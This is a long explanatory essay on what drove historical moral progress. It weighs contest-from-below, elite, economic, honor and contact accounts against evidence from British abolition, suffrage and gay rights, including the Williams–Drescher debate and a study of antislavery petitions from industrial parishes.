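# What drove historical moral progress: contest from below, elites, economic change, honor or contact between groups

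## What counts as moral progress, and what are the rival explanations of it?

Moral progress is a change in a society's norms, practices or institutions that makes them morally better. The usual examples are the abolition of slavery, the extension of the vote to women and workers, and the legal equality of gay people. Scholars agree on these examples much more than on their causes. Some credit the people who protested and rebelled, some credit the rulers and judges who changed the law, and others think new technology and new sources of wealth were the main causes.

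The disagreement matters for AI policy because the decentralist argument, one case for giving everyone an obedient AI, rests on the premise that moral progress depends on open contest. If contest contributed little to past moral progress, that premise is doubtful.

The definition leaves open what counts as "better". The philosopher Sauer approves of this in *Moral Teleology* (2023). He thinks the concept means only that things improve morally, and that writers who include less suffering or more respect for dignity in it are stating moral views, though he shares them. Someone who doubts that a change was an improvement can still ask why it happened.

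A harder question is whether the cause of a change affects whether it counts as progress. Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), discuss the edict of 212 in which the Roman emperor Caracalla extended citizenship to all free adult men under Roman rule. Some historians suspect that he wanted taxes, recruits and quiet provinces. Buchanan and Powell count the edict as moral progress whatever his motives, but reserve "moral progress in the robust sense" for changes in which people exercise or improve their moral capacities, such as moral reasoning and emotion. They would not count a fall in disease that owed nothing to human action as moral progress at all. Sauer counts any morally welcome social change as progress, partly because nearly all such changes depend on human cooperation.

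The robust sense has a serious drawback for a study of causes. It excludes every change that people made purely from self-interest, which would rule out an economic explanation by definition.

### The three standard cases

Evans (2017) writes in *A Working Definition of Moral Progress* that "essentially everyone" accepts the outlawing of slavery and the beginning of women's suffrage as paradigm cases of moral progress. Agreement about gay rights is newer and weaker. Buchanan and Powell's list of about ten examples has entries for slavery, political participation and the rights of women, but none for gay people. *Moral progress*, a survey by Sauer, Blunden and colleagues (2021), does include gay rights, as a case of "demoralization", in which a society stops condemning something that was never wrong.

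Britain banned the slave trade within its empire in 1807. Its emancipation law took effect in 1834, as Macmillan's textbook chapter *The Abolition of Slavery* recounts, but a compulsory "apprenticeship" tied most of the freed people to their former masters until 1838. The University of Idaho's *Emancipation timeline* dates the end of slavery to 1848 in the French and Danish colonies, 1863 in the Dutch colonies, 1865 in the United States, 1886 in Cuba and 1888 in Brazil. Forced labor more broadly lasted much longer. Almost 100 countries still had it on a large scale at the end of the Second World War, 31 in 1975 and nine in 2024, according to Our World in Data figures reprinted in HumanProgress's *Almost all countries have ended large scale forced labor*.

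Britain extended the vote to a growing share of men in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and to nearly all of them in 1918. On 19 September 1893, New Zealand became the first self-governing country in which women could vote in parliamentary elections, according to NZHistory's *Suffrage and beyond*. American women gained a constitutional right to vote in 1920, and British women gained the vote on equal terms with men in 1928. The Pew Research Center found that 129 of 198 countries and territories enfranchised women between 1893 and 1960. Switzerland did so only in 1971 and Liechtenstein in 1984.

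England and Wales legalized private sex between men over 21 in 1967. The Netherlands opened marriage to same-sex couples in 2001. In the United States, the Supreme Court struck down the remaining laws against gay sex in 2003 and required every state to allow same-sex marriage in 2015.

Sauer and colleagues report that some critics object to starting from examples like these because the method takes the present for granted and reinforces Eurocentric ideas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Progress* notes that the philosopher Dale Jamieson, who drew up a well-known list of paradigm cases, concedes that it may reflect the liberal culture of his own time. This is a fair worry about what counts as progress, but it matters less for an inquiry into causes. A bigger problem for that inquiry is that all three cases are successes. Even if petitions preceded every success, they may have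 preceded many failures too. It is therefore more useful to compare these cases with places and decades in which the change came late or not at all.

The cases also differ in which changes researchers can document and explain. For abolition and suffrage, the record is mostly laws, votes and campaigns, and there were no opinion polls when Britain banned its slave trade in 1807. For gay rights, surveys track what ordinary people thought from year to year, so researchers can examine whether opinion changed before or after the law.

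### Five accounts of the cause

The **contest account** holds that moral progress comes mainly from dissidents and excluded groups who challenge accepted practice by argument, protest, revolt or example. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson is its leading defender. In *The Social Epistemology of Morality* (2013), she calls this process "contention" and includes lawsuits and revolutions. In *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014), she adds practical experiments, such as the free labor systems that followed slavery, whose terms the freed people disputed.

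In the **elite account**, leaders, legislators, judges or conquerors bring about the change and the public follows. Caracalla's edict would be an example. Philosophers have written little about this account, and Sauer mentions "dissatisfied elites" only in passing. Political scientists have a mechanism for it called the elite cue, which is a signal from a party, leader or institution that its followers use to form their own opinions.

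The **material account** attributes moral progress mainly to changes in technology, wealth and economic interest. Sauer draws on the historian Ian Morris, who links a society's values to its source of energy. Foragers tend to dislike hierarchy and tolerate violence, farmers accept hierarchy, and people in fossil-fuel economies tend to favor equality and peace. Sauer also cites the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who found that economic development shifts attitudes to authority, gender and sex in a roughly predictable direction.

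The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah proposed the **honor account**, in which a practice ends when it comes to bring shame instead of respect. He told Big Think that honor is "an entitlement to respect" under some code. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's summary, Appiah argues that people widely believed the British slave trade and Chinese footbinding were immoral long before either ended. If so, reformers needed something other than more argument to end these practices.

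According to the **contact account**, attitudes improve when people come to know members of the group they look down on. In the version that Sauer quotes from the philosopher Peter Railton, people from the two groups need to work together toward a common goal, and living in the same town is not enough.

Each account implies something about the order of events, their timing and the places where change should stall.

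| Account | Who should move first | When change should come | Where it should fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest | Dissidents and the people whom the practice harms | After sustained protest, litigation or revolt | Where rulers can silence or isolate challengers |
| Elite | Rulers, legislators or judges, ahead of the public | With a new ruler, statute or verdict; opinion moves later | Where the powerful gain from the practice, or their followers ignore them |
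| Material | People whose livelihood or interests have shifted | After a change in technology, wages or wealth | Where the practice still pays |
| Honor | Insiders who care how others regard them | Quickly, once the practice attracts contempt | Where the practice still earns respect |
| Contact | People with friends, relatives or colleagues in the group | Gradually, as acquaintance spreads | Where the groups live apart or meet only as master and servant |

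Some of these implications conflict, so the accounts can be tested against each other. If a country gave up a practice while it was still highly profitable, that counts against the material account. If majorities supported a reform only after the courts had imposed it, the contest account is at least incomplete. Other implications overlap. For example, the contest and honor accounts would explain a rapid change after a loud campaign equally well.

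### What "main driver" can mean

Part of the dispute arises because "main driver" can mean what started a change, what spread it, what determined when it happened, or what it could not have happened without. Historians of abolition already separate some of these questions. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Christopher Leslie Brown describes his book *Moral Capital* as an explanation of why the British campaign against the slave trade began in the late 1780s and not earlier. When the careers organization 80,000 Hours interviewed him, it treated the origins of antislavery feeling, its growth into a movement, its timing and its supposed inevitability as separate topics.

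In an invented country, servants may not testify in court. They petition against the rule for thirty years, and parliament ignores them. Then the railways arrive, and workers begin to move from job to job under short contracts. Employers find that they cannot enforce those contracts when half the witnesses may not testify. They take up the servants' old bill, and parliament passes it within two years. A neighboring country builds the same railways but has no petitioners and no bill. Its employers turn to private arbitration, and the rule remains law for another fifty years.

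The petitioners started the reform and the railways determined its date, so historians who credit either are partly right. Both causes were also enabling conditions, meaning that the reform could not have happened when it did if either had been missing, though neither brought it about alone. The reform was also contingent, meaning that it could easily have come much later, as it did next door.

The example also shows why it is risky to ask what percentage of a change each cause explains. The early repeal would not have happened without both the petitions and the railways, so all of it could be credited to either one. It is better to ask narrower questions about the size of a cause's effect, such as how many years earlier a change came, or how much further it went, in places with more of the suspected cause.

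Still, a factor can contribute so little that it hardly counts as a cause. Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, imagine that moral reasoning was the main cause of 10% of the decline in hostility to gay people, and then of half a percent. They propose that a cause matters if change would have slowed noticeably or stalled without it.

### Reasoning that persuades many, and reasoning that persuades a few

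Rehren and Blunden also distinguish between direct and indirect ways that moral reasoning can cause progress, and the distinction applies across the accounts. Reasoning is a direct cause if it changes enough individual minds that the changes add up to a change in society. It is an indirect cause if it changes only a few minds and the new view then spreads by other means, such as the prestige of those who hold it, legal or economic pressure, or conformity.

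Most philosophers who credit reasoning with moral progress have the direct route in mind. Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell offer the most developed version. They think people change their views through "consistency reasoning", in which someone notices that she judges two cases differently, finds no difference between them that she considers relevant, and gives up the weaker judgment. Rehren and Blunden reviewed the evidence and found three studies behind the general claim, all about the order in which people read moral dilemmas. In one of them, by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, participants judged two ways of sacrificing one person to save five, pushing the victim and causing his death without touching him. Reading the pushing case first moved the average rating of the other case by half a point on a seven-point scale.

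That shift is small compared with a change from "slavery is just" to "slavery is unjust". Psychologists also have other explanations for it, and trolley dilemmas may reveal little about how people come to see others as equals. Small shifts could add up over a lifetime if people reasoned often and the effects lasted, but Rehren and Blunden know of no study that followed people long enough to find out. They conclude that "we have no idea" whether reasoning drives moral progress directly.

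This gap in the evidence does not prove that argument is powerless, and it does not rule out indirect effects. A pamphlet might persuade forty legislators, who then change a law, and everyone else might get used to the new law. The pamphlet would then have had a very large effect while persuading few people. Here the contest account describes the start of the change and the elite account describes its spread.

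### Telling causes from correlations

Rehren and Blunden say that showing one thing caused another requires showing that the two go together, that the cause came first, and that no third factor produced both. Each is hard to establish from historical evidence. Personal contact and tolerance go together, for example, but tolerant people may be quicker to make friends across group lines. Rising prosperity may make people both better informed about other groups and more generous toward them, without the information causing the generosity. Averages can also mislead, because a country may become better informed and more tolerant over the same decades even if the people who learned the facts are not the ones who became more tolerant.

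Researchers have partial remedies, and their work often uses three statistical terms. The standard deviation, written σ, measures spread and puts effects from different studies on a common scale. An effect of 0.2σ would move a person from the middle of a bell-shaped distribution to about the 58th percentile.

A difference-in-differences comparison takes the change over time in places more exposed to some cause and subtracts the change in places less exposed. The result measures the effect of the cause if both sets of places would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

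An instrumental variable is an outside factor that changes the suspected cause and affects the outcome only through it. Rain on the day of a march might serve as one, since it keeps marchers at home for reasons unrelated to local politics. If towns where it rained later vote differently from otherwise similar towns where it stayed dry, the size of the march is the likely reason.

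## Why might open contest correct moral errors?

Protest may change a society's morals without improving them, so the contest account needs a reason to expect the new morals to be better. Elizabeth Anderson offers the most detailed one. She thinks that judging past changes by present moral beliefs begs the question, since people naturally prefer the norms they already have. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, Anderson (2023) proposes evaluating the process of change instead. If people reached their new norms by learning something, that is a reason to believe they made progress.

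In the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), Anderson says that moral inquiry needs techniques to counter the biases of privilege and power, and she compares them to double-blind trials in medicine. Such a trial, in which neither patients nor doctors know who received the drug, does not guarantee a true result, but it removes a known source of error.

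### How power distorts moral judgment

Anderson argues that people who can impose their demands on others without having to answer to them find it hard to tell what is right from what they want. As the philosopher Agnes Tam explains in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, such people tend to distort the facts or the principles in ways that make their own duties seem lighter, often without noticing. The same happens to powerful groups, which seldom hear from the people they have power over.

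One of Anderson's examples is Nicolas de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French philosopher who held that slavery violated universal human rights but wanted most slaves to wait decades for their freedom. He imagined that people freed at once would form mobs and take revenge, and that their former masters could teach them to handle freedom responsibly. He asked for no such delay in giving women equal rights. Anderson concludes that he was biased. That may be right, but one man's inconsistency is weak evidence that power caused it. Slave owners could obstruct emancipation, and Anderson says that Latin American governments adopted gradual schemes partly to win them over. Condorcet may have made a similar calculation.

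Anderson (2015), in *Moral bias and corrective practices*, contends that argument largely failed to expose moral errors in the American debate over slavery. White abolitionists appealed to the Golden Rule and to the equality of all people before God. Slavery's defenders could accept both principles and dispute how they applied. Asking slaveholders to imagine themselves in the slave's place failed for similar reasons. Many philosophers recommend "reflective equilibrium", adjusting one's principles and one's judgments about particular cases until they agree. This method would not clearly have favored the abolitionists either, because white abolitionists shared some of their opponents' racist and authoritarian premises.

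### What contention adds to argument

Anderson therefore looks to contention, by which she means people complaining about the rules, demanding new ones, and acting in ways that stop the old rules from working as usual. The powerful then have to pay attention, because they can no longer count on obedience. They also receive information they lacked or had ignored.

For example, slaveholders published many books claiming that slaves were happier than wage workers in the North. Anderson points out that slaves kept escaping to the North, while few if any free workers went south to become slaves. In the French Caribbean and the American South, slaves also broke tools and defended themselves against violent masters. Officials responded by granting limited rights, such as free Saturday afternoons and a procedure for complaints.

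Black abolitionists changed what the antislavery movement asked for by demanding full political and legal rights. White abolitionists had tended to dwell on cruelty and poverty, and to think they owed slaves sympathy and protection.

The escapes help explain why open contest might favor the side that is right. A slaveholder could print as many books as an abolitionist, but he could not point to free workers who wanted to be slaves. When a moral error rests on a false belief about what the people at the bottom want or can do, those people can supply evidence that nobody else has.

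This reasoning does not cover every moral error. Animals and small children cannot organize, yet many countries have laws that protect them. The norms for treating them must have improved in some other way, so moral progress does not always require resistance by the victims.

### Free labor as an experiment in living

Anderson calls her second technique an "experiment in living". People live under a new arrangement, find out what it does to everyone affected, and revise it. She applies this to free labor in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States, all of which had to decide what would replace slavery.

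White reformers had fairly definite ideas about what freed people should become. When Britain ended slavery in Jamaica, its government used the apprenticeship period to turn slaves into wage laborers, as Griffith-Hughes (2003) describes in *A Mighty Experiment*. Salaried magistrates supervised the change and took over the planters' power to punish. British abolitionists often said they hoped freed people would become "peasants". *Slaves and Peasants in the Era of Emancipation* (2020) argues that they meant a contented plantation workforce, much the same as slaveholders had in mind, rather than smallholders or tenant farmers.

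Many freed people grew food for their own families instead of sugar, and refused to work long hours for someone else. They spent that time with their families or recovering from injuries. According to the Lowcountry Digital History Initiative's *After Slavery*, freed people in the Carolinas tried to get land by squatting, buying small plots and forming cooperatives.

White observers took the short hours and the fall in output as signs that freed people were lazy or unfit for freedom. According to Tam, Anderson replies that the same observers admired independence and thought a free man should be his own boss. Freed people who farmed for themselves were living by that ideal, but the observers failed to recognize this.

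So people have to interpret the results of an experiment in living, and planters and officials alone would have judged this one a partial failure. Anderson therefore wants the people affected to help design the experiment and decide what it showed. She argues that in all three countries the freed people's resistance produced more freedom than white abolitionists would have granted because of their own arguments alone, and that it partly corrected racist beliefs.

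The example supports her claim that the freed people knew things the reformers did not. It is weaker evidence about how much difference their resistance made, because she compares what happened with what white abolitionists would have set up by themselves, which no country tried. The correction was also far from permanent in the American South, where white governments later took the vote away from most Black citizens and imposed segregation for several generations.

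### Kitcher's method

The philosopher Philip Kitcher also thinks that moral progress depends on how people reach their conclusions, but he describes the process in more detail. His model is a well-run meeting. Lane (2023), in *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress*, sets out three conditions for it: everyone the decision might affect takes part, knows the relevant facts as well as possible, and treats the others sympathetically and as equals.

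The meeting begins when someone seeks relief from a situation. If the others would agree under those conditions that the problem is urgent, they propose solutions and try them. They can stop when everyone affected would endorse the result. The change counts as progress if later rounds of the same process would keep it.

Kitcher's proposal fills two gaps in Anderson's account. One is that contention can force people to listen without making them listen well. For example, a strike may win concessions from an employer who has learned nothing about the strikers. Kitcher's conditions describe what listening well would require.

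The other gap is that some people do not complain about the restrictions they face. If girls grow up learning that public life is unsuitable for them, many women may accept the restriction, and even sympathetic men may conclude that nothing is wrong. Kitcher calls this "false consciousness". He proposes that societies review their restrictions periodically, even when nobody has objected. He would also let members of a restricted group try the options denied to them, since that is the only way to find out what they can do.

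The proposal is much less convincing as a causal explanation of past progress. No parliament or movement has met these conditions. Kitcher says that an approximation of the ideal conversation emerges from history if we "collapse the stereotypes, focus only on the heroes". But failed reforms may have used the same method. Lane says the claim that a single method lies behind the standard cases of progress is empirical and possibly false.

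### Security, and the "main motor"

Buchanan and Powell ask when people become willing to include outsiders at all. They argue that hostility to other groups is an adaptive response that develops under some conditions, rather than a fixed product of evolution. They compare it to the armor that water fleas grow when they detect predators. In human societies, the signs of danger include infectious disease, violence between groups and competition for scarce resources. People learn to distrust strangers where these threats are strong, and can extend moral concern more widely where they are weak.

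In *Butchering Benevolence*, Sauer (2019) summarizes the resulting claim as saying that favorable social and economic conditions allow a more inclusive morality to last. This is more plausible than the claim that a country must reach a certain level of security before reform can begin. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807, when it was at war with Napoleon and life expectancy in England was only about 40 years.

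The security account also explains a different part of the change from Anderson's: why people who already have rights become willing to share them. The rebels who ended slavery in Haiti did not need to feel safe to want their own freedom. Both accounts could in principle be right, because pressure might start a reform and security might determine whether the rest of society comes to accept it.

Julia Hermann goes further in *The dynamics of moral progress* (2019). She argues that the "main motor" of moral progress is change in the social, economic and epistemic conditions (those affecting what people can know) under which people make moral judgments. She argues against the philosopher Michele Moody-Adams, who thinks that people typically first reach a deeper understanding of a concept such as justice, and leaders, lawyers and teachers then put it into practice.

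Hermann thinks this gets the relationship wrong, because people also learn what justice requires by changing laws and trying out policies. In her Justice Everywhere blog post *Moral progress in beliefs and practices*, she adds that some of the relevant changes come from self-interest or convenience and have little to do with justice.

Much of this is compatible with Anderson, who also believes that people learn from changes in practice. A fugitive slave's published testimony changes what readers in the North know, and therefore their epistemic conditions, so contest is one cause of the changes that Hermann thinks drive moral progress. The disagreement is about social and economic conditions. If wages, cities or new industries would have changed people's moral judgments even without protest, contest matters less than Anderson thinks. Hermann's argument cannot settle this, because it is a philosophical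 case against Moody-Adams and does not measure either cause. Detailed histories of particular reforms are more likely to help.

### Too few cases

Anderson draws sweeping conclusions from a few examples, most from the abolition of slavery and some from the American civil rights movement. She told the Prindle Institute for Ethics that "nothing ever happens" when people confront mass oppression by sitting in a room and talking, and that only disruptive action really forces change. Her examples can show that disruption sometimes works, but they are too few to establish that it is the only thing that does.

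It is also unclear from these cases whether contest caused the moral change or resulted from it. In *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, Rehren and Blunden point out that many people who speak publicly for a moral cause may be joining a change already under way for other reasons. Marches and petitions could likewise grow because opinion is already moving in their favor.

Tam disputes one of Anderson's central examples, the British campaign against the slave trade. Anderson thinks this movement corrected the biases of the powerful. Tam replies that most of the campaigners were white Britons, though Black writers such as Olaudah Equiano and Ottobah Cugoano took part, and that the people enslaved in the colonies could not confront the traders directly. She also doubts that there was much moral error to correct. British defenders of the slave trade mostly avoided the question of justice and stressed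 the trade's economic value. Like Appiah, she thinks the public already considered slavery wrong, and she adds that people went along with it because everyone else did.

If Tam is right, the campaign changed what Britons expected of each other more than it changed their moral beliefs. It would still be a case of contest, and the movement would still deserve much of the credit, but it would give little support to the idea that contest works by exposing mistakes. Anderson accepts that private conviction is not enough to change habits that rest on shared expectations. Tam objects that she then explains those expectations as another effect of power.

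### Movements that made things worse

Any cause can use petitions, boycotts and local committees. When the interviewer in *Interview by Simon Cushing* remarked that the National Rifle Association had learned from the abolitionists' methods, Anderson (2014) agreed that social movements are not progressive in themselves. They also do not automatically lead their members toward the truth.

The defense of slavery is an example. Many American politicians of the founding generation had called slavery a necessary evil. As abolitionists stepped up their attacks in the 1830s, slavery's defenders became bolder, and in 1837 Senator John C. Calhoun called it "a positive good". So the argument over slavery seems to have made the public morality of the white South worse, at least for a time.

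A defender of the contest account can reply that the South did not allow open contest. Slaves had no say in its politics, and Southern postmasters refused to deliver abolitionist pamphlets. From 1836 to 1844, the House of Representatives set aside antislavery petitions without debating them. This reply is reasonable, but it means that contest improves morals only if the stronger side cannot shut it down, which is a narrower claim.

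Eugenics is a different problem, because it spread through open debate. Eugenicists wanted to improve the human population by controlling who had children. They founded societies, gave lectures and exhibited at state fairs. Many considered themselves progressive reformers. Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilization law in 1907, the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law in 1927, and American states sterilized roughly 60,000 people.

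Anderson asks whether a movement is "speaking truth to power", since the value of doing so lies in correcting the biases of the powerful. Eugenics fails this test because doctors, scientists and legislators were imposing their views on poor people and on patients in institutions. It also fails Kitcher's conditions, since the people whom the states sterilized had no part in the decision.

Anderson's test works less well for movements that attack people both above and below them. The Workingmen's Party of California, founded in 1877, spoke for struggling white workers, who had some real grievances, and denounced the railroad owners. It also campaigned under the slogan "The Chinese must go", and in 1882 Congress barred Chinese laborers from entering the country. The party went wrong by failing to meet Kitcher's conditions, because it did not treat Chinese workers as equals with a claim to be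 heard.

Anderson faces the same difficulty with the Tea Party, the conservative American movement that began in 2009. She approves of its anger at favors for big business, but criticizes its bigotry and its unwillingness to listen to a wider range of opinion. So besides considering whom a movement opposes, she needs a standard for whom it should listen to.

Both philosophers end up with the narrower claim that contest improves morals when everyone affected can take part on roughly equal terms. Blunden and Lane (2024), in *Vindicating universalism*, object that this assumes all human beings have equal moral status. They quote Anderson's remark that "the key to moral insight is receptiveness to others in their full humanity". A slaveholder who denied that slaves were his equals would not have accepted that as a neutral rule of inquiry. The method was supposed to show that modern moral beliefs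 are better than older ones without assuming that they are, but it seems to assume the most important of those beliefs.

Blunden and Lane suggest another reason for confidence in equal status. They argue that norms that apply to all humans help large numbers of strangers cooperate, and that these norms work best when people value them for their own sake. This might reassure someone who already believes in equality. But if they are right, such norms may have spread partly because large societies needed them, and protest would then explain less of their spread.

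The narrower claim can be understood in two ways. Lane reads Kitcher as saying that a change is progress simply because it came from the right process. If so, fair contest improves morals by definition, and no historical example could count against the claim. Anderson's comparison with drug trials suggests the more modest claim that contest makes a good result more likely. That claim could be false, and testing it would take a record of many contests, including those that ended in exclusion laws and forced sterilization.

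## Did economic change lead Britain to abolish slavery?

The best-known version of the material account comes from Eric Williams, a historian who later became prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), he argued that Britain ended slavery when it stopped serving British capitalism. Most specialists now reject his version. There is better evidence for a different economic explanation, that industry gave more power to people who already disliked slavery.

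### Williams and the sugar colonies

Williams made two claims, which the historian David Brion Davis set out in The New York Review of Books in 1988. One was that profits from the slave trade and the plantations supplied much of the capital for the Industrial Revolution. Economic historians still argue about that, but even if it is true, it would not by itself explain abolition.

Williams's other claim was that the British sugar colonies in the Caribbean went into irreversible decline after the American War of Independence. In his account, their soil was wearing out, their labor was inefficient and many planters were in debt. Trade rules that favored colonial sugar in the British market kept the planters in business, and they grew more than that market could absorb. Meanwhile British industry was expanding and relied less on these colonies, and manufacturers wanted freer trade with the rest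 of the world. Williams argued that overproduction forced Britain to abolish the slave trade in 1807 and colonial slavery in 1833.

He admired the campaigners' skill as propagandists. He thought they won because powerful economic interests had already turned against the planters.

### "Econocide"

The historian Seymour Drescher attacked the decline claim in *Econocide* (1977). He argued that public pressure led Britain to destroy a profitable business in 1807, which he called "econocide". He used statistics on overseas trade, which Williams had also relied on. Trade between Britain and its Caribbean colonies grew sharply from the early 1780s to the end of the century. The colonies' share of all British overseas trade peaked in the early nineteenth century, and its long decline began well after 1807. Without the figures on share, Williams could have replied that trade with the colonies was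 growing more slowly than the rest of British trade.

Britain also gave up an economic opportunity when it abolished the slave trade. It had recently acquired fertile territory in Trinidad and Demerara, and its navy could have secured a near monopoly of the trade. Demand for goods produced by slaves was rising. David Eltis, another historian Davis reviewed, found that British sugar consumption rose by 80% between 1785 and 1805 while cotton imports quadrupled.

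The 1807 ban on the slave trade hurt British planters because slave populations in most of the Caribbean shrank without new captives. Between 1807 and 1834 the number of slaves fell by 11% in Jamaica and by 25% in the newer British sugar colonies. Planters in Cuba and Brazil kept importing Africans and took advantage of the growing market. Any economic trouble in the British colonies by 1833 was therefore partly a result of the ban, and Williams cannot treat all of it as an independent cause of abolition.

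A narrower version of the decline thesis is more plausible. The historian David Beck Ryden argues that the planters suffered a short crisis of overproduction between 1799 and 1807. Animal Charity Evaluators, which studied abolition for lessons about animal advocacy, describes how the crisis developed, though it has since archived the work as below its current standard. Sugar prices rose after a slave revolt began in 1791 in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, Europe's largest sugar supplier. British planters borrowed to expand and doubled their output by 1800. Rival colonies such as Cuba also expanded, and could sell more cheaply on the European continent. By 1799, 100 of Jamaica's 830 estates had changed hands to pay debts, and creditors had begun proceedings against another 115.

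In a 2012 exchange in The New York Review of Books, Barbara Solow cited Ryden's findings in support of Williams. Davis replied that Ryden rejects much of what Williams believed, including the idea that slavery was an inefficient way to organize labor. He also cited Drescher's objection that Ryden often overlooks how the war with Napoleon disrupted exports. In 1806 and 1807 Britain supplied a larger share of the Atlantic market for sugar and coffee than ever before.

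The glut may still have affected the date of the ban by helping the bill through the House of Lords, which had failed to pass earlier ones. But it cannot explain why Britain kept the ban for decades while its foreign competitors profited from importing slaves.

### The price of abolition

When Parliament abolished slavery itself, it paid slave owners £20 million in compensation, about 5% of Britain's GDP. Figueroa and Fouka (2023), in *Structural Transformation and Value Change*, cite a much broader estimate of the cost of abolition by the political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape. It includes the navy's costs, lost trade and higher sugar prices, and comes to about 1.8% of national income a year from 1808 to 1867.

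These figures count against the idea that Britain profited from abolition, but they do not show that members of Parliament (MPs) expected such large losses. Some abolitionists had promised economic gains. James Ramsay argued that free workers would grow sugar more effectively than slaves. Thomas Clarkson made a weaker claim, that planters who could no longer buy slaves would treat the ones they had better and get more work from them. According to Davis, the British were dismayed to learn that free laborers would not accept the conditions that had made sugar so profitable. The MPs who voted for abolition in 1833 therefore knowingly accepted some losses but did not foresee how large they would be.

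The naval patrols against foreign slave traders are a better test, because Parliament could see what they cost and had several chances to end them. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) summarizes a study of the patrols by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan. At their peak, around 1850, the patrols occupied more than 14% of the Royal Navy's fleet. Gwee and Tan found that ideology was the main factor explaining support for the patrols in the votes on ending them.

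Protecting British planters was evidently not the government's main aim. Planters may have wanted the patrols, which stopped rivals from getting cheap labor, but Britain went on paying for them after it opened its market to Cuban and Brazilian sugar in the 1840s. Opening the market also shows that the government's moral commitment had limits, since British workers were now consuming sugar grown by slaves.

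### Wage labor as the alternative

Davis agreed with Drescher that slavery was profitable, but still saw a connection between capitalism and abolition. In *The Problem of Slavery in the Age of Revolution* (1975), he observed that Quakers and other Protestants outside the Church of England were prominent in early industry and in the campaign against the slave trade. He argued that condemning slavery helped make wage labor respectable. If the evil of slavery was that one person owned another, a factory worker who could legally quit was free, however long the hours. The pottery manufacturer Josiah Wedgwood, a famous abolitionist, ran his factory autocratically.

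The Nation's *Slavery in the Modern World* says Davis was analyzing the sometimes unintended social effects of abolitionist ideas, not describing a capitalist plot to distract attention from the factories, as some readers thought. This makes his view more believable but harder to test, because a belief can be useful to a class without having spread for that reason. Drescher also found much of the movement's support among artisans and miners, who felt threatened by the new labor relations and had no reason to make them look respectable. Sinha, in *The Problem of Abolition in the Age of Capitalism*, says Davis tended to ignore Black abolitionists, whose writings were a crucial part of the movement.

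Eltis links the two kinds of labor more concretely. For much of the eighteenth century, the British elite relied on low wages and harsh vagrancy laws to make poor people work. Bishop Berkeley and the philosopher Francis Hutcheson recommended enslaving beggars. Later in the century, employers began to see that people would work harder for higher wages if there were things they wanted to buy. Many of those things, such as sugar, tobacco and cotton cloth, came from slave plantations. Once British employers had less need to force people to work, forced labor overseas was easier to criticize.

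The philosopher Nigel Pleasants argues from this history that moral criticism of an institution can take hold only when there is a workable alternative, which in the case of slavery was wage labor. For thousands of years, most people accepted slavery as a natural and inevitable part of society. Radical moral criticism of it spread only in the late eighteenth century, and within about a hundred years the institution had collapsed. Pleasants finds the commonsense explanation, that reformers at last recognized how evil slavery was, inadequate. He thinks people went along with slavery because they could not conceive of doing without it, not because they didn't know it was wrong.

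If Pleasants is right, the availability of wage labor as an alternative to slavery made abolition possible. That fits Tam's and Appiah's view that many Britons already thought slavery was wrong. But it does less to explain why abolition came when and where it did. The Dutch had relied on wage labor at home for centuries, yet they kept slavery in their colonies until 1863.

Britain also had no proven substitute for slavery in the Caribbean. After emancipation it brought in hundreds of thousands of indentured workers, most of them from India, and still could not restore the sugar colonies to their former position. At most, then, abolition required people to believe that an alternative would work. Ramsay and other abolitionists were trying to persuade them that it would, so they helped create the condition that Pleasants says their campaign depended on.

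### How industry could change who had power

Figueroa and Fouka propose that a new industry can strengthen opposition to slavery by making some people richer and more influential. This happens if those people already object to slavery and earn little from it. It does not require anyone's values to change or anyone to profit from abolition.

Their model treats joining the campaign as a choice that each social group makes. A group joins if

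v ≥ s + c/d

where v is how much the group values abolition, s is the income from slavery that it would lose, c is the cost of campaigning, and d is how much its support would raise the chance of success.

Suppose a group values abolition at 10, would lose 1 if it happened and would spend 1 on campaigning. If its support would raise the chance of success by 5 percentage points, it would have to value abolition at more than 1 + 1/0.05 = 21 to join the campaign, so it stays out. If the group grows rich enough to raise the chance by 20 points, that threshold falls to 1 + 1/0.2 = 6, and it joins.

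Campaigning also becomes easier as more groups take part. Figueroa and Fouka therefore expect that the Quakers joined first, because they objected most strongly, followed by industrialists and then the rest of the middle classes. Landed families might stay out even if they earned little from slavery, because their values were more conservative.

### Petitions from coal and mill country

To test this, Figueroa and Fouka traced 12,124 antislavery petitions to the towns that sent them to Parliament. The petitions come from 14 campaign years between 1788 and 1833, and the towns lie in 9,134 parishes in England and Wales.

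Nobody recorded industrial output parish by parish, so the researchers used two substitutes. One was the share of a parish that lay over coal-bearing rock, multiplied by national coal consumption in each year. The other was the number of water mills in the parish in the fifteenth century, multiplied by an index of national industrial output. Old mills are informative because early factories ran largely on water power and needed people with mechanical skills. The researchers then looked at whether petitioning grew faster in parishes with more coal or more mills. Like a difference-in-differences comparison, this cancels out any permanent difference between parishes.

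Over the whole period, petitions increased by 19.4% more in the parishes with the most land over coal than in parishes with none, and by 21% more in parishes with ten old mills than in parishes with none. When Figueroa and Fouka allowed for terrain, soil and location, the coal estimate fell by about a third and the mill estimate by about a fifth. The percentages are rough, because the average parish sent fewer than one petition every ten campaign years and the calculation adds one to every count to handle zeros.

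Parishes with medieval mills may also have differed from others in ways that began to matter only later. Figueroa and Fouka therefore used an instrumental variable, the combination of water flow and steep ground that makes a good mill site. They controlled for flow and slope separately, so that only the combination counted. The estimated effect of mills was still positive, but 15 to 20 times as large as before. They suggest that the estimate grew because the old mills were in wealthier, more conservative places, or because the mills on the best natural sites were the ones that led to factories.

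Such a large jump is also a reason for caution about the instrument, which is valid only if good mill sites affected petitioning through industry alone. Methodism grew quickly in many industrial districts, and Methodists signed antislavery petitions in large numbers in 1833. The researchers controlled for Quaker meeting houses in some comparisons but not for Methodist chapels.

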